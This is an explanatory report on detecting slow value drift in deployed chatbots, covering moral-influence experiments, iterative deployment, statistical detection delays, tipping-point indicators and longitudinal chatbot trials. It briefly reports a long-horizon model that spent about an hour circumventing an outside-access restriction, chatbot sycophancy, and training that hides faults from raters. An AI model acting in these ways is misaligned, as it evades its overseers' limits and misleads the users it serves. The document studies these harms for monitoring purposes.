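# Early-warning indicators for slow value drift in deployed AI

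## What slow value errors are and why ordinary testing misses them

A slow value error is a fault in what an AI system aims at or encourages, whose harm builds up gradually and is too small to see in any single interaction. Suppose a chatbot settles its users' moral questions slightly too readily. A woman asks whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. The chatbot advises against it and gives two sensible reasons, where a good friend might first have asked what she thinks she owes him. The exchange does her no harm, and a safety reviewer would pass it. Now suppose 500 million people each ask the chatbot one such question a week for two years. They would receive 52 billion verdicts with the same slight bias, and would have two years' less practice at working out such questions themselves.

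The figures are invented, but the conditions behind them are real. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, passed a billion weekly users in under four years, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) describes how people who once took moral questions to forums such as Reddit now take them to chatbots built on large language models (LLMs). Many of these people regard the chatbots as unbiased. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) includes a group of real conversations in which an assistant made judgments about its users' spending, dating and careers, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges, and users frequently adopted its standards.

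Experiments suggest that such conversations can change people's moral judgements. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with a chatbot that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Just after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to judge by rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to judge by consequences. When participants judged the same dilemmas alone two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. About two-fifths of the first gap and a quarter of the second had faded, which is more than the "only slight decay" reported in the abstract. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to shift the judgements of 53 people. On a nine-point scale of immorality,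 participants' ratings of the same conduct fell from about 7.5 before the chat to 7.0 after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one, which indirectly suggests that they did not notice its attempt to influence them. The sample is small, and the chatbot always argued for ratings nearer the middle of the scale, where repeated ratings tend to move anyway, although Teng and colleagues report checks that rule out this explanation.

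In both experiments the chatbot was built to argue for a side. An ordinary assistant presumably pushes far less hard, but it does so every week, and at this scale a small push is enough to change many people's answers. If opinion on a moral question follows a bell curve centred on the line between yes and no, moving everyone a tenth of a standard deviation in the same direction changes the answer of about 4% of them. Out of 500 million people that is 20 million, and hardly any of them could detect the change in themselves.

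### Three processes behind the phrase "value drift"

Writers on AI safety often call such cases "value drift". The term covers three processes, and a method that detects one of them can be useless for detecting another.

The chatbot may have a fixed fault, giving hasty verdicts without ever changing. Each hasty verdict leaves somebody with a slightly worse decision, and the harm adds up even if nobody's outlook shifts. An engineer who reran the same test on the model every month would get the same score each time. To detect the harm, researchers would need to track how users' lives go over time and compare them with similar people who didn't use the chatbot or used a version without the fault. Without that comparison, they couldn't separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that happened over the same period.

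A model's values can also drift from version to version, with each release leaning a little further than the last. Detecting this requires testing every version with the same prompts, or scoring real conversations with each version the same way. In April 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compared two versions for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It found half as much in relationship advice from Claude Opus 4.7 as from its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Comparing a version only with its predecessor can still mislead, because ten successive increases of 3%, each easy to dismiss as noise, compound to 34%. Testers therefore also need to compare each new version with the same old one.

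Users and institutions also adapt to the system. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person's goals can change over months of use, while most training and evaluation methods assume that they stay fixed. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of the expertise they needed to check the AI's output. The paper adds that employers may raise their expectations of speed and volume until a helpful tool becomes a necessity. Detecting these changes requires measuring people and institutions repeatedly against a fixed standard. The measurements have to include tests of skill and records of actual choices as well as self-reports, because someone who has come to think of moral questions as things to look up will report that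 the chatbot serves her well.

Only version change and adaptation are strictly drift, because a fixed fault doesn't change anyone's values. All three can produce slow value errors, and they can reinforce one another. For example, the next version learns from replies rated by users who have already adapted, which may entrench a bias.

### Why tests before release do not find them

Before release, a company typically gives a model a large set of prompts and scores each reply separately. Each reply about the brother's loan is acceptable. Scoring a million more would not help, because the fault is a slight lean across very many replies, none of them bad enough to fail. The verdicts testers record may also be less reliable than they look. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) observes that evaluations of moral judgement tend to pose the question in one format and treat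 the answer as a property of the model.

Testing replies separately also misses how a user's remarks are spread over time. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions signs of mental distress ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens within one conversation, but may point to growing risk if it is spread over ten weekly sessions, although the amount of text is about the same.

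In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people rate or compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Denton and colleagues use the term "alignment myopia" for the assumption behind this method, that what people prefer in the moment is a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. A crisp moral verdict brings immediate relief, but any loss of practice at moral reasoning comes after the rating. This training could therefore unintentionally produce a chatbot that gives verdicts too readily, and that chatbot would then score well on a test that used similar ratings.

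### Release, observe, correct

AI companies respond to the limits of laboratory testing with what they call iterative deployment. They release a system, observe what happens, correct the faults, and apply the lessons to the next release. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the reasoning. The company once expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden jump, and it treated early systems with outsized caution, at first withholding its model GPT-2. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also thinks gradual release gives society time to adapt.

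Iterative deployment assumes that harm becomes visible before it is hard to undo. Let *D* be the detection delay, the time from the start of a harmful change until a method can reliably detect it. Let *C* be the time a correction takes, and *R* the time until the harm is hard to reverse. Iterative deployment protects people only if *D* + *C* < *R*. For a chatbot that starts insulting its users, *D* might be hours. For the chatbot with the ready verdicts, nobody knows *D*, and *R* depends on how quickly people lose the habit of judging for themselves and how slowly they regain it. OpenAI lists shifts in dominant values and norms among possible failures, but its post describes no monitoring aimed at them.

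Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the post on related grounds, arguing that it tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A slow value error would never meet that bar, because the evidence for it is a statistical tendency that people can dispute and the danger is by definition not immediate.

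Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), gave an early account of why slow value errors are hard to catch in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't find ways to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. Christiano argues that machine learning makes society much better at the first kind of task, and so pushes it towards goals that are easy to measure, such as reported satisfaction instead of a good life, or a sense of security instead of actual safety. For a while, people notice the gap and correct their measures. As the systems grow more complex, the corrections become too hard for humans to reason through and are themselves left to trial and error. Meanwhile, people really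 are getting richer, and informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Christiano doubts that there will necessarily be a moment when everyone recognises the failure.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) adds two ways in which the cycle can fail. One is that harm can take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but a test would have had to run for decades at large scale to reveal its harm to people, and its public use in effect became that test. The other is that correction can hide the problem. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the error messages on his dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the customers' problems continue unseen. He thinks training on human ratings works the same way, removing the faults that raters see and leaving those they overlook. Any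 early-warning scheme faces a similar risk, because a company that trains its model to score well on an indicator may make the indicator useless without removing the harm.

Defenders argue that real use reveals what no laboratory test can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that behaved in unwanted ways during limited internal use. It once spent about an hour finding a way around a restriction on outside access. Existing tests had caught none of this behavior. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited use. Anthropic's work on sycophancy comes closer to a slow value error. The company studied how people seek personal guidance and changed its training data, and the rate of sycophancy fell.

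A second defence against slow value errors is that people may correct them after discovering them. In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would promptly use it to build better-aligned AI and largely reverse the harms, so a long slow decline would be unstable. Christiano, whose median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, agreed that the slow phase could look brief from outside. He suggested that the time between things going seriously wrong and an outright takeover by machines might be on the order of a year. If he is right, a warning method that needs two years of data would be too late for the worst case, though it may still help in milder ones.

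Iterative deployment has a fair record with faults that leave a trace in logs, where people can find and count them. Sceptics worry about harm that appears only in people's lives, possibly of a kind nobody thought to measure. Iterative deployment has hardly any record with such harm, and its success there will depend on whether someone builds measurements that the training process does not also optimise.

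### The precedent of social media

Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, by The News in Data's count, so researchers had more time to study it as it grew than they have had with chatbots. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) draws on that experience. Every post in a feed can be permissible while the feed as a whole stays persistently narrow. Feedback also shapes later behavior. In one study the paper cites, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage went on to express more of it. Checking each post on its own would reveal neither pattern.

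From this, Li and colleagues draw what they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis, which holds that safety work focused on vivid catastrophes, isolated outputs and identifiable incidents underestimates harms that depend on a history of use. They give three reasons why such harms stay hidden. A gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgement leaves nothing that an investigator can copy and inspect. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since a person who grows isolated while using an assistant may be isolated because of it, or may use it because she is isolated. And measuring these harms requires contestable choices about outcome, duration and baseline. Li and colleagues hypothesise that chatbots may make matters worse than feeds did, because they write a fresh answer to the user's latest objection, may remember earlier sessions, and do so in private.

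Li and colleagues are equally firm that nobody should presume repeated AI use to be harmful. People seek advice to change their minds, and a useful assistant may leave someone more confident or less lonely. Anyone who alleges harm has to name the adverse outcome and show how it relates to use. For the chatbot with the ready verdicts, being unable to give one's own reasons for a choice might count as an adverse outcome, but spending less time agonising would not. Li and colleagues answer the objection that such research is costly and delays good products by arguing that the evidence should match the role, with more of it for a permanent personal adviser than for a tool that does one isolated task.

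The precedent should also temper expectations, because it can take a long time to detect slow harm or to establish that there is none. In 2020, sixteen years after Facebook's launch, one of the studies that Li and colleagues rely on found that the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and small or absent for the rest.

### What to measure, and when it moves

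An indicator is a quantity that people track because a change in it may signal harm. A leading indicator changes before the harm is large. For the chatbot in the example, this could be the share of moral questions it answers without asking for the user's own view. A lagging indicator changes only after the harm is large. Here, that would be people's measured ability to reason through a dilemma, which would decline.

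Li and colleagues distinguish between the system's behaviour (it repeatedly endorses the user's account), the pattern of use (the user asks for advice more often) and the outcome (her human relationships satisfy her less). Behaviour is quick to measure. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and published its results on 30 April, so the data were at most two months old. The study found sycophancy in 9% of conversations that sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These percentages don't show whether anyone's relationships suffered. Outcome measures can show this, but they take longer. A yearly survey that begins at launch cannot show a change in less than twelve months, because it needs two readings.

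A behaviour is a good leading indicator only if someone has shown that it causes the outcome. Li and colleagues propose several candidates, including repeated unwarranted endorsement and increasingly narrow recommendations, but say that all of them still need validation.

The main proposals for noticing slow value errors in time differ in which of these things they measure:

- Longitudinal studies measure the same people several times to see who changes and by how much.
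- In a staged rollout a company releases a change to successive groups of users, and it can keep a randomly chosen group, the holdout, without the change for months or years as a comparison.
- Surrogates are short-run measurements from which researchers predict a long-run effect.
- Measures of epistemic diversity follow the range of distinct claims, ideas or answers in a body of text or a population, which would shrink if millions of people settled on the chatbot's favourites.
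- A welfare audit is a periodic check, preferably by an independent party, of whether users are better off by standards other than how much they use the product.
- Analysts who track conversation logs and model versions look for change in what the system does and in what people ask of it.
- Monitoring of society at large relies on sources such as population surveys and public statistics, and can pick up effects on people who never opened the chatbot.

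## How long it takes to detect a slow change

A warning comes in time if the detection delay *D* plus the correction time *C* is less than *R*, the time until the harm is hard to reverse. *R* can vary from one harm to another, so a figure for *D* is of little use without some estimate of *R*.

Between the start of a harmful change and its correction, five things have to happen:

- The effect grows from nothing to a size that somebody could find.
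- Somebody measures it, which may take days with a company's own logs and up to a year with an annual survey.
- Analysts tell it apart from noise, the chance variation between one reading and the next.
- Researchers attribute it to AI, having ruled out other causes such as a recession or a change in schooling.
- A company or regulator accepts the finding and acts on it.

*D* covers all the time up to attribution, and *C* is the time it takes to act. It makes sense to calculate growth and noise together, because a larger effect can be detected with fewer readings.

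### Comparing two groups

Suppose researchers randomly assign 300 people to the chatbot with the ready verdicts and another 300 to a version without that fault. After *T* months, they ask all 600 what relatives owe each other. If the faulty chatbot moves its users' average opinion by *b* standard deviations a month, the two groups' averages will differ by *bT* standard deviations.

Chance also makes the groups differ. With *n* people in each, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance component) is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting an effect that doesn't exist, and want an 80% chance of finding one that does. This second figure is the study's power. To meet both standards, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach the 5% threshold, and another 0.84 so that chance pulls the result back below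 the threshold only one time in five. The minimum detectable effect is therefore 2.8 × √(2/*n*). The drift reaches that size when

*T* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) / *b*

| People per group | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Delay if *b* = 0.01 | Delay if *b* = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.229 | 23 months | 114 months |
| 5,000 | 0.056 | 5.6 months | 28 months |
| 50,000 | 0.018 | 1.8 months | 8.9 months |

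If opinion on a yes-or-no question began evenly split, even a slow drift of 0.01 standard deviations a month would change the answers of about 9% of users in 23 months, or 45 million out of 500 million. With 50,000 people per group, researchers could detect the drift when 0.7% had changed. Halving the detection time requires four times as many people.

By the same formula, a two-week deactivation trial would need more than 600,000 people per group to detect two weeks' worth of this drift, although it might need fewer if deactivation quickly reversed effects that had built up earlier. A year-long holdout with 50,000 people per group could detect a drift as slow as 0.0015 standard deviations a month.

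Researchers can shorten the delay without recruiting more people by measuring each participant before the study starts and adjusting for that score. Much of the noise comes from lasting differences between people, and the adjustment can remove part of it. If the earlier and later scores have correlation *r*, the adjustment multiplies the standard error by √(1 − *r*²). With *r* = 0.7 this factor is 0.71, and the delay for 300 people per group falls from 23 months to 16.

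Repeated measurement reduces the rest of the noise, which comes from a person's mood or attention on the day. Suppose stable differences between people account for 70% of the variance of a single score and passing fluctuations for 30%. If researchers average four scores at the start and four near the end, and adjust for the starting average, the delay falls to about 9 months. These gains shrink in long studies because people change for other reasons, so a score from two years ago predicts a person's current score less well than one from last month.

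The total time also includes analysis, attribution and correction. Attribution takes almost no time, because people were assigned to chatbots at random. If the analysis takes two months and the correction three, then without the adjustments, the study with 300 per group needs about 28 months from the start of the drift to its correction, and the study with 50,000 needs about 7. Both would be fast enough if a habit of judgement takes five years to lose, but only the larger study would fit within the year or so that Christiano suggested for the worst case.

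### Watching a single series

Often there is no comparison group. A polling organisation can ask a fresh sample the same questions every month, but it may have no way to find similar people whom chatbots haven't affected. It must then decide each month, from a single series of readings, whether to raise an alarm. If it ran a separate test at the 5% level each month, it would raise a false alarm every 20 months on average even if nothing changed, and it would ignore the data from earlier months.

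Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem. Its standard tool is the CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page devised. The analyst expresses each reading as a number of standard errors above its normal level, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. She resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises the alarm if it crosses a threshold. With an allowance of 0.25, successive readings of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9 produce totals of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.85. None of those readings would attract attention alone, but a long run of similar readings would eventually push the total over the threshold.

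Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay before a change is detected. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a review of the field, treats this trade-off as the fundamental problem. Let *g* be the average number of months between false alarms when nothing has changed. In 1971 Gary Lorden asked how short the delay could be for a given *g*. He judged each method by its average delay when the change comes at the worst moment for detecting it, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work, explains.

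Detecting a sudden and lasting shift takes roughly ln(*g*) divided by the information in one reading, where *g* is the average number of readings between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) sets out the formula. The information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of readings after and before the change, which measures how strongly a typical reading after the change supports the conclusion that a change has occurred. For normally distributed readings that shift by *d* standard errors, it equals *d*²/2. With monthly readings and one false alarm tolerated every 100 months, a sudden shift of half a standard error would take about 37 months to detect. Lorden showed that the CUSUM approaches this limit as false alarms become rare, and Moustakides later proved that no method does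 better by Lorden's standard.

A slow value error is more likely to grow gradually than to appear all at once. As late as 2003, Krieger, Pollak and Yakir, in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression*, found "virtually no literature" on detecting gradual change while the readings are still coming in. They modelled such change as a series that is flat until some unknown date and then starts to climb, and they applied the method to the rate of global warming. The same three statisticians had already worked out the shortest possible detection delay in *Detecting a Change in Regression* (Yakir, Krieger and Pollak, 1999). They showed that for a steady drift the total information grows with the cube of time, and that the CUSUM again approaches this minimum delay.

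The calculation takes three steps. Let *s* be the standard error of a monthly reading and *b* the monthly drift in the same units.

1. After *i* months the average has moved by *bi*, so that month's reading contributes information of *b*²*i*²/(2*s*²).
2. Over *T* months these contributions add up to about *b*²*T*³/(6*s*²).
3. The alarm should come when the total reaches ln(*g*), which gives

*T* ≈ (6 × ln(*g*) × *s*² / *b*²)^(1/3)

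If the drift is a tenth of a standard error a month (*b* = 0.1*s*) and the analyst tolerates one false alarm every 100 months, the expression in brackets is about 2,763. Its cube root is about 14, so the delay is about 14 months. A drift ten times slower takes about 65 months to detect. Tolerating more false alarms shortens the delay only a little, because the delay depends on the cube root of the logarithm of *g*. Accepting a false alarm every 10 months instead of every 100 would cut the 14-month delay by about three months.

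This formula is an approximation, and it gives longer delays than published calculations do. Knoth's software documentation, *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*, lists average delays that Zou, Liu and Wang published in 2009 for three versions of the CUSUM, each with about 1,730 readings between false alarms. For a drift of 0.1 standard errors per reading, the published delays range from 14.2 to 15.4 readings, and the formula gives 16.5, which is 7 to 16% too long. For a drift of 0.01, they range from 57 to 69 readings, and the formula gives 76, which is 10 to 34% too long.

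Real methods beat this lower limit because the limit becomes exact only as false alarms become vanishingly rare. For sudden shifts, Liang and colleagues give a more precise version that subtracts a constant from ln(*g*), which matters more when *g* is small. The 14 months are therefore probably somewhat pessimistic for an analyst who knows the series' normal level and variability.

Few analysts of AI's effects will know that much. *Factors affecting the detection of trends* (Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues, 1998) covers a harder case, in which scientists studying environmental data such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation have to estimate the starting level from the same series as the trend. Its formula allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of a high month to follow a high month. For a drift of 0.1*s* a month, it gives about 24 months of readings if the months are independent and about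 34 if the correlation between neighbouring months is 0.5. These figures are for a single test at the 5% level with 90% power, so they aren't strictly comparable with the 14 months, but 14 to 34 months is a fair range for a drift of this speed.

Readings from before the drift began are especially valuable. Yakir and colleagues point out that if a series already had a trend of unknown size, a change of slope that was present from the first reading cannot be distinguished from no change. A survey that starts after most people have begun using chatbots may have this problem permanently.

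### Shocks that move everyone

Larger samples make *s* smaller, but they can't remove the effects of elections, scandals and wars, which move all respondents at once. Suppose opinions drift by 0.01 standard deviations a month. A survey of 10,000 people has a standard error of 0.01, and if that were the only source of noise, the formula would give a delay of 3 months. But if shocks such as elections typically move the average by 0.1 standard deviations in a month, *s* can't fall below 0.1 however many people take part, and the delay goes back to 14 months.

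That calculation assumes that each shock is gone by the next month. If shocks are permanent, they add up, and after *T* months their combined effect has a typical size of *u*√*T*, where *u* is the typical size of one month's shock. The drift has to outgrow this combined effect to be detected, which takes (2.8*u*/*b*)² months for a single test with 80% power. Even with monthly shocks of 0.03 standard deviations, that is 71 months, or nearly six years.

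Analysts can rarely tell from a short series which kind of shock they are dealing with. For an ozone record from Tateno in Japan, Weatherhead and colleagues' best estimate of the time needed to detect a given trend was about 14 years, but with only two years of data from which to estimate the autocorrelation, the true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 20. *Naturally Trendy* (Cohn and Lins, 2005), which discusses river flows and temperatures, argues that people seldom dispute the size of an observed trend, but that its statistical significance depends on subjective assumptions about the process that generates the noise. A company and its critics could therefore agree on every number in a survey and still disagree about whether anything had changed.

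A sudden jump in the readings also delays detection. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that a volcanic eruption or a new instrument can lengthen the wait by 50% or more, because scientists have to estimate the size of the jump as well as the trend. Rewording a survey question or replacing the software that classifies conversations could have the same effect on a data series about AI.

A comparison group removes most of the effect of shared events. An election that both groups live through moves both averages and drops out of the difference between them, so the two-group formula has no term for common shocks. The protection weakens if researchers assign whole cities instead of individuals, because local shocks then affect one group and not the other. The comparison fails if the chatbot's influence spreads to people who don't use it, because the comparison group then drifts too.

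### False alarms from watching many indicators

Nobody knows in advance which harm will occur, so a cautious monitoring team will want to watch everything. Suppose it runs 50 independent indicators, each set to give one false alarm every 100 months on average. Together they will produce a false alarm about every two months. If one of the 50 really is drifting and the drift takes 14 months to detect, the other 49 will raise about seven false alarms in that time, and investigators will have to look into each one.

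Collecting more data doesn't lower the rate of false alarms either. A larger sample reduces the noise, but the analyst sets the alarm threshold in units of that noise, so the threshold falls in proportion.

The monitor can set stricter thresholds. To keep the whole set of 50 indicators to one false alarm in 100 months, each must average 5,000 months between false alarms. By the formula for gradual drift, this raises the delay only from 14 months to 17. The delay grows more in a two-group study. A study that tests 20 independent outcomes at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Testing each at 0.25% brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but lengthens the delay with 300 people per group from 23 months to 32. Researchers can avoid most of this added delay by naming one or two main outcomes before the study begins, though they may name the wrong ones.

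Real indicators also tend to move together. This makes separate false alarms less frequent, but one election can set off a dozen alarms in the same month, which may look like strong confirmation of a harm.

How many false alarms to accept depends on how much disruption they cause. *Early warning signals* (2013), a review of warning methods in ecology, describes this choice as economic as well as statistical, since many false alarms may be worth accepting if a missed collapse would do more harm. An alarm that leads a company to run another test causes little disruption, so a monitor can raise many of them. But if an alarm means withdrawing a product, companies would soon learn to ignore a monitor that was often wrong.

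### Generic signs of an approaching tipping point

Ecologists have developed another kind of warning, which needs neither a comparison group nor a theory of what is going wrong. Some systems absorb growing pressure with little visible change, then shift abruptly to a different state, and the shift is hard to reverse. Near such a tipping point, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. Because each disturbance lasts longer, the system's state on one day is more like its state the day before, so autocorrelation rises. Disturbances also accumulate, so variance rises.

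A simple model shows how large the effect can be. In the model, random shocks of constant size hit a system that keeps a fixed share of its deviation from normal each month. The system's variance is 1.3 times that of the shocks if it keeps half of the deviation, and 5.3 times if it keeps nine-tenths. An analyst could in principle see this increase in the data without knowing what the system was or what caused the shocks.

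These signs take a long time to measure. To detect a rise in autocorrelation from 0.5 to 0.7 with 80% power, an analyst would need to compare two stretches of about 250 readings each, by the usual large-sample formula. With monthly readings, that is about 20 years before the rise and 20 years after it. Daily readings would shorten each stretch to about eight months, but only if the quantity being measured recovers from disturbances within days.

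Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) tested the method on honeybee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They began with mathematical models in which rising mortality among foraging bees leads the colony to a tipping point, so theory predicts the warning signs. In simulated records one year long, no lasting and statistically significant sign appeared, however often they sampled. In records of 10,000 days, the signs became detectable after about 1,600 days, or more than four years.

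Proverbio and colleagues then tested the indicators on ten real hives in northern Italy. Five were infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, and five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the hives that collapsed, as the theory predicts, but also in the healthy hives. The team scored each indicator by how well it separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Variance scored 0.32 on daily averages and 0.53 on the full data, and autocorrelation scored 0.48 and 0.38. The average temperature, which falls as a colony weakens, did slightly better at 0.57 and 0.66. Ten hives are too few to estimate these scores precisely, but the results don't support relying on the generic signs.

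Elsewhere the record is mixed, and past collapses can make it look better than it is. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that a system can collapse through a run of bad luck without approaching a tipping point. Such a run can raise variance and autocorrelation just before the collapse, so a researcher who studies only systems that collapsed will find false warnings. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Watson, 2019) describes systems in which variance and autocorrelation instead fall before a switch, because the forces that pull the system back to its current state grow stronger. Public opinion could conceivably behave like this if millions of people consulted the same chatbot after every piece of news and it steered them back to the same answer.

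The absence of warning signs does not mean the system is stable, either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many interacting parts, stable parts can mask the growing variance of a part that is about to become unstable. A monitor that measured only the stable parts would detect nothing unusual.

A more basic difficulty is that many slow value errors may involve no tipping point. Proverbio and colleagues class such smooth changes among those for which theory doesn't predict critical slowing down. Suppose the chatbot moves average opinion by the same small amount every month. After a scandal or an election, opinion still returns to its average as quickly as before, though that average has shifted. Once an analyst subtracts the trend, variance and autocorrelation are the same in the last year as in the first. If she leaves the trend in, a drift of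 0.1*s* a month raises the variance by about 48% over a 24-month window, but a CUSUM on the average would probably have raised the alarm some ten months earlier.

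## Following the same users over time

The formula for comparing two groups assumes that researchers can find suitable people, measure them more than once and keep them in the study. These tasks are most of the work in a longitudinal study. Researchers studying AI have given chatbots to randomly chosen people, taken chatbots away from existing users, and followed users without intervening.

### From recruitment to dropout

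In a deactivation experiment, randomly chosen users stop using a product for a time. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran one with 625 American ChatGPT users between May and July 2026 (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026). Its design includes every step of a longitudinal trial.

The team screened 7,900 people on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, have had an account for at least a month, use Chrome as their main browser, and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Half of the 1,250 who qualified ended up in the study. The $40 limit excluded people who would want more money to go a week without a chatbot, and they may be the people chatbots have changed most.

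Participants then completed a baseline, a set of measurements taken before anything changes, by answering questions about their loneliness, emotional state, well-being, social contacts and work. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI in which researchers first measured emotional dependence on the chatbot after a week of use. Any dependence that formed in that week therefore counts as part of the starting point. A baseline also lets researchers adjust for starting scores. In the same trial, loneliness at the start predicted loneliness at the end with a coefficient of 0.88, so the adjustment would cut the standard error roughly in half if the spread of scores stayed about the same.

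Zhao and colleagues then sorted participants into blocks by how heavily and for how long they had used ChatGPT, and randomly assigned people within each block to one of two groups. They asked 306 people to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and 319 people, the control group, to avoid them for one day. They included the one-day break so that joining the study would feel similar for both groups, making people less likely to drop out or adjust their answers because of their group.

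A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each participant's list of ChatGPT conversations, which includes those held on a phone. For other assistants on a phone, the team relied on participants' own reports. Among those who completed the final survey, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the one-day group complied fully. Participants filled in five surveys from baseline to the end of the break, eleven short daily questionnaires, and a follow-up survey two weeks later.

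Some participants always drop out before a study ends. If a chatbot made some users so withdrawn that they stopped answering surveys, an analysis of only those who finished would leave out the people it had harmed. Researchers usually analyze everyone in their randomly assigned group, whether or not they complied, and use every answer people gave before dropping out. This works if the dropouts' later answers would have been much like those of people who stayed and had given similar earlier answers. Nobody can check that assumption, because the dropouts never gave those later answers.

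### Giving people a chatbot

Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and collected over 300,000 messages. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. By the end, participants felt slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The researchers acknowledge that the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes. Nearly half the participants already used ChatGPT at least a few times a week, so for them the trial may have changed the kind of conversation more than the amount.

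People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to nearly 28. Although the analysis adjusts for how lonely people were at the start, some may have talked to the chatbot more because their month was going badly.

Comparisons between the assigned topics are more reliable. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses them in an essay arguing that most people who come to AI for emotional support don't set out to find it. A worker asks for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague who provoked it, and gets a warm reply. The next time something upsets her, she may go straight to the chatbot. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a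 human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With freely chosen topics the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, and with non-personal topics they were negligible. All three groups took part during the same month, so the season can't explain the differences.

Shi and colleagues describe the process as path dependence, in which each choice makes the same choice more likely next time. The trial does not test this directly, because it recorded a stated preference just twice. It would have had to follow people for longer to learn whether they confided in friends less often or found it hard to go back.

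Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to a control group that played word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. With about 90 people in each group, however, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, before any adjustment for starting scores, so it could easily have missed a smaller harm. People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also reported that it affected their social lives more, but both answers were self-reported, and the researchers had not assigned anyone to see Replika as human.

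A much larger trial gives a more informative negative result. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Emotional health differed by 0.00 standard deviations between people who talked to warm versions and those who talked to cold ones (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so a month of warmth made at most a very small difference for the average participant.

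Other measures did change. In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, this advantage had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people with a warm version felt an average of 6 points sadder when their conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of all participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they regard as a possible sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one. A single-session study would have recorded the warm versions' appeal but missed the later changes.

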